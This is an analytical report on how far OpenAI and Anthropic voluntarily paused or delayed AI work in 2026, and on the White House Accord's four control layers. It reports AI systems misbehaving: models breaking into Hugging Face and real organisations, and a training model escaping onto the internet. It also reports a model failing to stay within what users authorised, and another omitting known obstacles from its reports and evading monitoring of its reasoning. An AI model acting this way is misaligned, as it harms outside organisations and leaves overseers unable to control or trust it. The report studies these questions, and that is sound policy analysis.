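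Some of the stricter practices made up for earlier gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* points out that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. These practices are also easier to reverse than a published commitment, and when OpenAI announced the revision of its framework in August, it did not say whether it would keep the clause about rivals. The framework matters because it covers precautions the law does not require. Since May 2026, OpenAI has described how it meets Californian and European requirements in a separate document (OpenAI, 2026).

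### What the companies gave up in 2026

The table lists the main occasions in the second half of 2026 when OpenAI or Anthropic stopped or delayed something valuable. The details of OpenAI's summer pauses come from its own posts.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Trigger | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in, July | Task by task, under new controls |
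| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in | After two weeks, before 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra's test results, 7 August | Release on 3 September, with advanced hacking abilities restricted |
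| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet, 20 September | After 11 days |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety and honesty tests | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and its riskier training environments | Break-ins during its own tests, disclosed on 30 July | After several weeks |
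| Anthropic | One stage of pretraining, the first phase of building a model | Wish to strengthen safety; no particular incident named | Not announced |

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it about a week later, and that it has since deactivated an unnamed model that played a key role. OpenAI described the cost of its response as "great" and admitted delays to frontier research, but did not give a sum or say when it first put its largest run on hold. The run was still on hold on 18 August, so the delay lasted at least ten days and could have lasted more than five weeks.

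In September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, relays OpenAI's account that training stopped for 11 days as a result, which would put the restart in early October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that training had "only recently resumed". Both accounts can be right if some runs restarted later than others, but OpenAI's figure is more precise.

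OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model fell short in tests that included honesty. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Its replacement arrived two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch.

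If OpenAI earns about $1.35 billion a week and the new model would have raised that by 10% (the invented figure used earlier for Anthropic), the delay cost it roughly $330 million to $900 million, or about 0.5% to 1.3% of a year's revenue. The true cost is probably near the low end of that range or below it, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and customers had been using it for only a few weeks.

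The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, was not clearly more honest than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In OpenAI's tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models behaved much alike on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model acts as its developers intend. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI may have corrected the worst faults of GPT-6.1 and still released a model somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related respect. Only a comparison of all three models on the same tests could show how much the delay achieved.

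The commercial cost of Anthropic's restraint is harder to estimate. In a post of 31 August, it said that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing an Axios report of 24 November, reports that Anthropic told Axios it had also postponed a stage of pretraining. Delaying pretraining can push back a whole generation of models, so this may have been its most expensive decision, but outsiders don't know how long the delay lasted or which model it affected.

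### Whether the restraint was voluntary

These episodes are evidence that developers will accept setbacks that no law requires. OpenAI could have kept training in July and released GPT-6.1 in October without breaking any obvious legal duty. It also seems not to have simply chosen convenient moments, since it was raising money and competing closely with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. Its September stoppage came less than a month after its largest run restarted.

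But most of the restraint followed incidents that were already public or that the companies would probably have had to disclose. Regulators, congressional committees and state attorneys general were also investigating the industry more aggressively, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach began in September, too late to explain the July pauses. A Federal Trade Commission investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, although the press learned of the investigation only in late September. If OpenAI knew it was being investigated, the threat of enforcement could also have influenced the summer pauses.

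Pauses after public incidents are weak evidence of commitment, because an opportunistic developer may also pause to limit the harm from publicity. Suppose a committed developer pauses after 80% of serious warnings, public or private, while an opportunistic one pauses after 80% of public incidents but only 10% of private warnings. If an observer initially thinks the two types are equally likely, a pause after a public incident leaves that estimate unchanged. A pause after a private warning raises the probability that the developer is committed to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

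The best candidates for restraint that no incident provoked are all open to doubt. Astra's August delay began with internal tests, not an accident, and OpenAI says the model had no part in the Hugging Face attack. But the tests came less than three weeks after OpenAI learned that its models had carried out that attack, when another lapse would have been especially damaging. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example, because OpenAI cancelled it over behaviour seen in testing and no outsider would have known about the results. But OpenAI announced the cancellation about a week after another OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining has no known trigger, but the only evidence for it is the company's own statement to a journalist.

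Both companies also limit who can use their models' strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI initially restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Such limits last longer than a pause, and they reduce sales and annoy some customers. But they cost the company much less than withholding the model would, because approved customers can still pay for the restricted functions and the limits protect the company from being blamed for a customer's attack.

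The developers also had a private reason to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A company that cannot contain its models risks its own secrets, so it has reason to fix the problem whatever regulators think. The same pattern appeared in the chemical industry, where membership of Responsible Care seemed to reduce accidents but not pollution. The 2026 pauses are weaker evidence of how developers would respond if a profitable model endangered only people outside the company.

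None of the known stoppages lasted long by the standards of the nuclear industry, where plants have closed for months or years. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days. Even if they had delayed its next model by that much, they would have used up about half of a seven-week lead. The actual delay was shorter because other work continued, and OpenAI released new flagship models in September and November. The companies showed that they could bear a stoppage of a few weeks, but not whether they would stop for a year.

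### Calls for a joint slowdown

Developers' statements suggest that they would not pause for a year on their own. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for joint limits and help with antitrust law. The only step Anthropic took by itself was to admit embedded evaluators. This fits the reasoning in its February policy and its statement to investors that it would slow down only if others did.

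OpenAI took a similar position. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports a September post in which OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that the industry should not pursue it until it could do so safely. OpenAI asked for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, and said they should cover both closed models and those that anyone can download. OpenAI gives up nothing by making the promise about self-improvement as long as the technology is out of reach. The promise would be tested if a system came close to meeting the description, because the company would then have to decide what counts as safe and as fully autonomous.

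Some employees want to go further. According to Exame, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom said unreleased models had become harder to control in tests. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. Neither company adopted such a limit. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 five days earlier, and the following day it began offering ChatGPT users a version for everyday conversation.

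These statements are useful evidence of what insiders believe, but a leading developer that asks everyone to slow down gives up little unless the others agree. An agreed slowdown might also protect its lead, so insiders could support the same proposal out of fear of an accident or fear of competition. Developers would be more convincing if they specified in advance what rivals must do, how anyone would check it, and what they themselves would then stop. Anthropic's appendix partly does this, but it requires "strong evidence" about its rivals without saying what would qualify.

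The claim that one company cannot act alone is also too broad. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone, and said in its November post that its new requirements slow its model releases. More accurately, a developer can pause briefly or take on a permanent burden such as monitoring and stay competitive, but expects to lose its place if it stops indefinitely. OpenAI did not need rivals to match its pauses, but it would probably need them to match a limit of the kind Pachocki wants, which has no end date.

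### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business is xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is a joint set of voluntary promises, like the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control in it. The signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. President Trump called the approach self-policing.

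On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | Purpose | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangers such as hacking or biological and chemical threats, and stop them gaining unintended access to systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
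| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor. A signatory that fell short might face criticism from the White House, but the President has said he opposes restrictions on AI development, so the threat of legislation is weak. Some commitments are also worded more softly than others. The companies agreed to hire an auditor, but only to "aim" to have their board committees meet.

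The auditor will check whether a company's controls work. The four layers do not include deciding whether those controls are strict enough or whether a model is safe to release, so a company with weak controls that function as intended could pass. The schedule also leaves little time for a thorough review. If a company hires its auditor and holds its board meeting on the last permitted days, the auditor has one month to examine the company's work before the board considers whether the company has complied.

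For the leading developers, the Accord mostly formalises things they already do. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions, and Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. Both companies also had evaluators working under agreements by late November. The Accord may require more of Nvidia, which makes chips and has less experience of publishing safety commitments, or of SpaceX, whose AI business has often published less than its rivals.

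The agreement's main value could be to give the six companies a common minimum standard, which would reduce the fear that caution only helps a competitor. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the alleged plan to slow development. The minimum also does not apply to companies that did not sign, including the Chinese developers whose free models compete with American ones.

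The Accord's dates make it easier to check than most voluntary promises. By the start of January 2027, the public should be able to ask each company which auditor it has hired. But the dates agreed on 3 December do not include one for publishing the auditors' findings, so the public may be able to confirm that a company has an auditor without learning whether its controls work.
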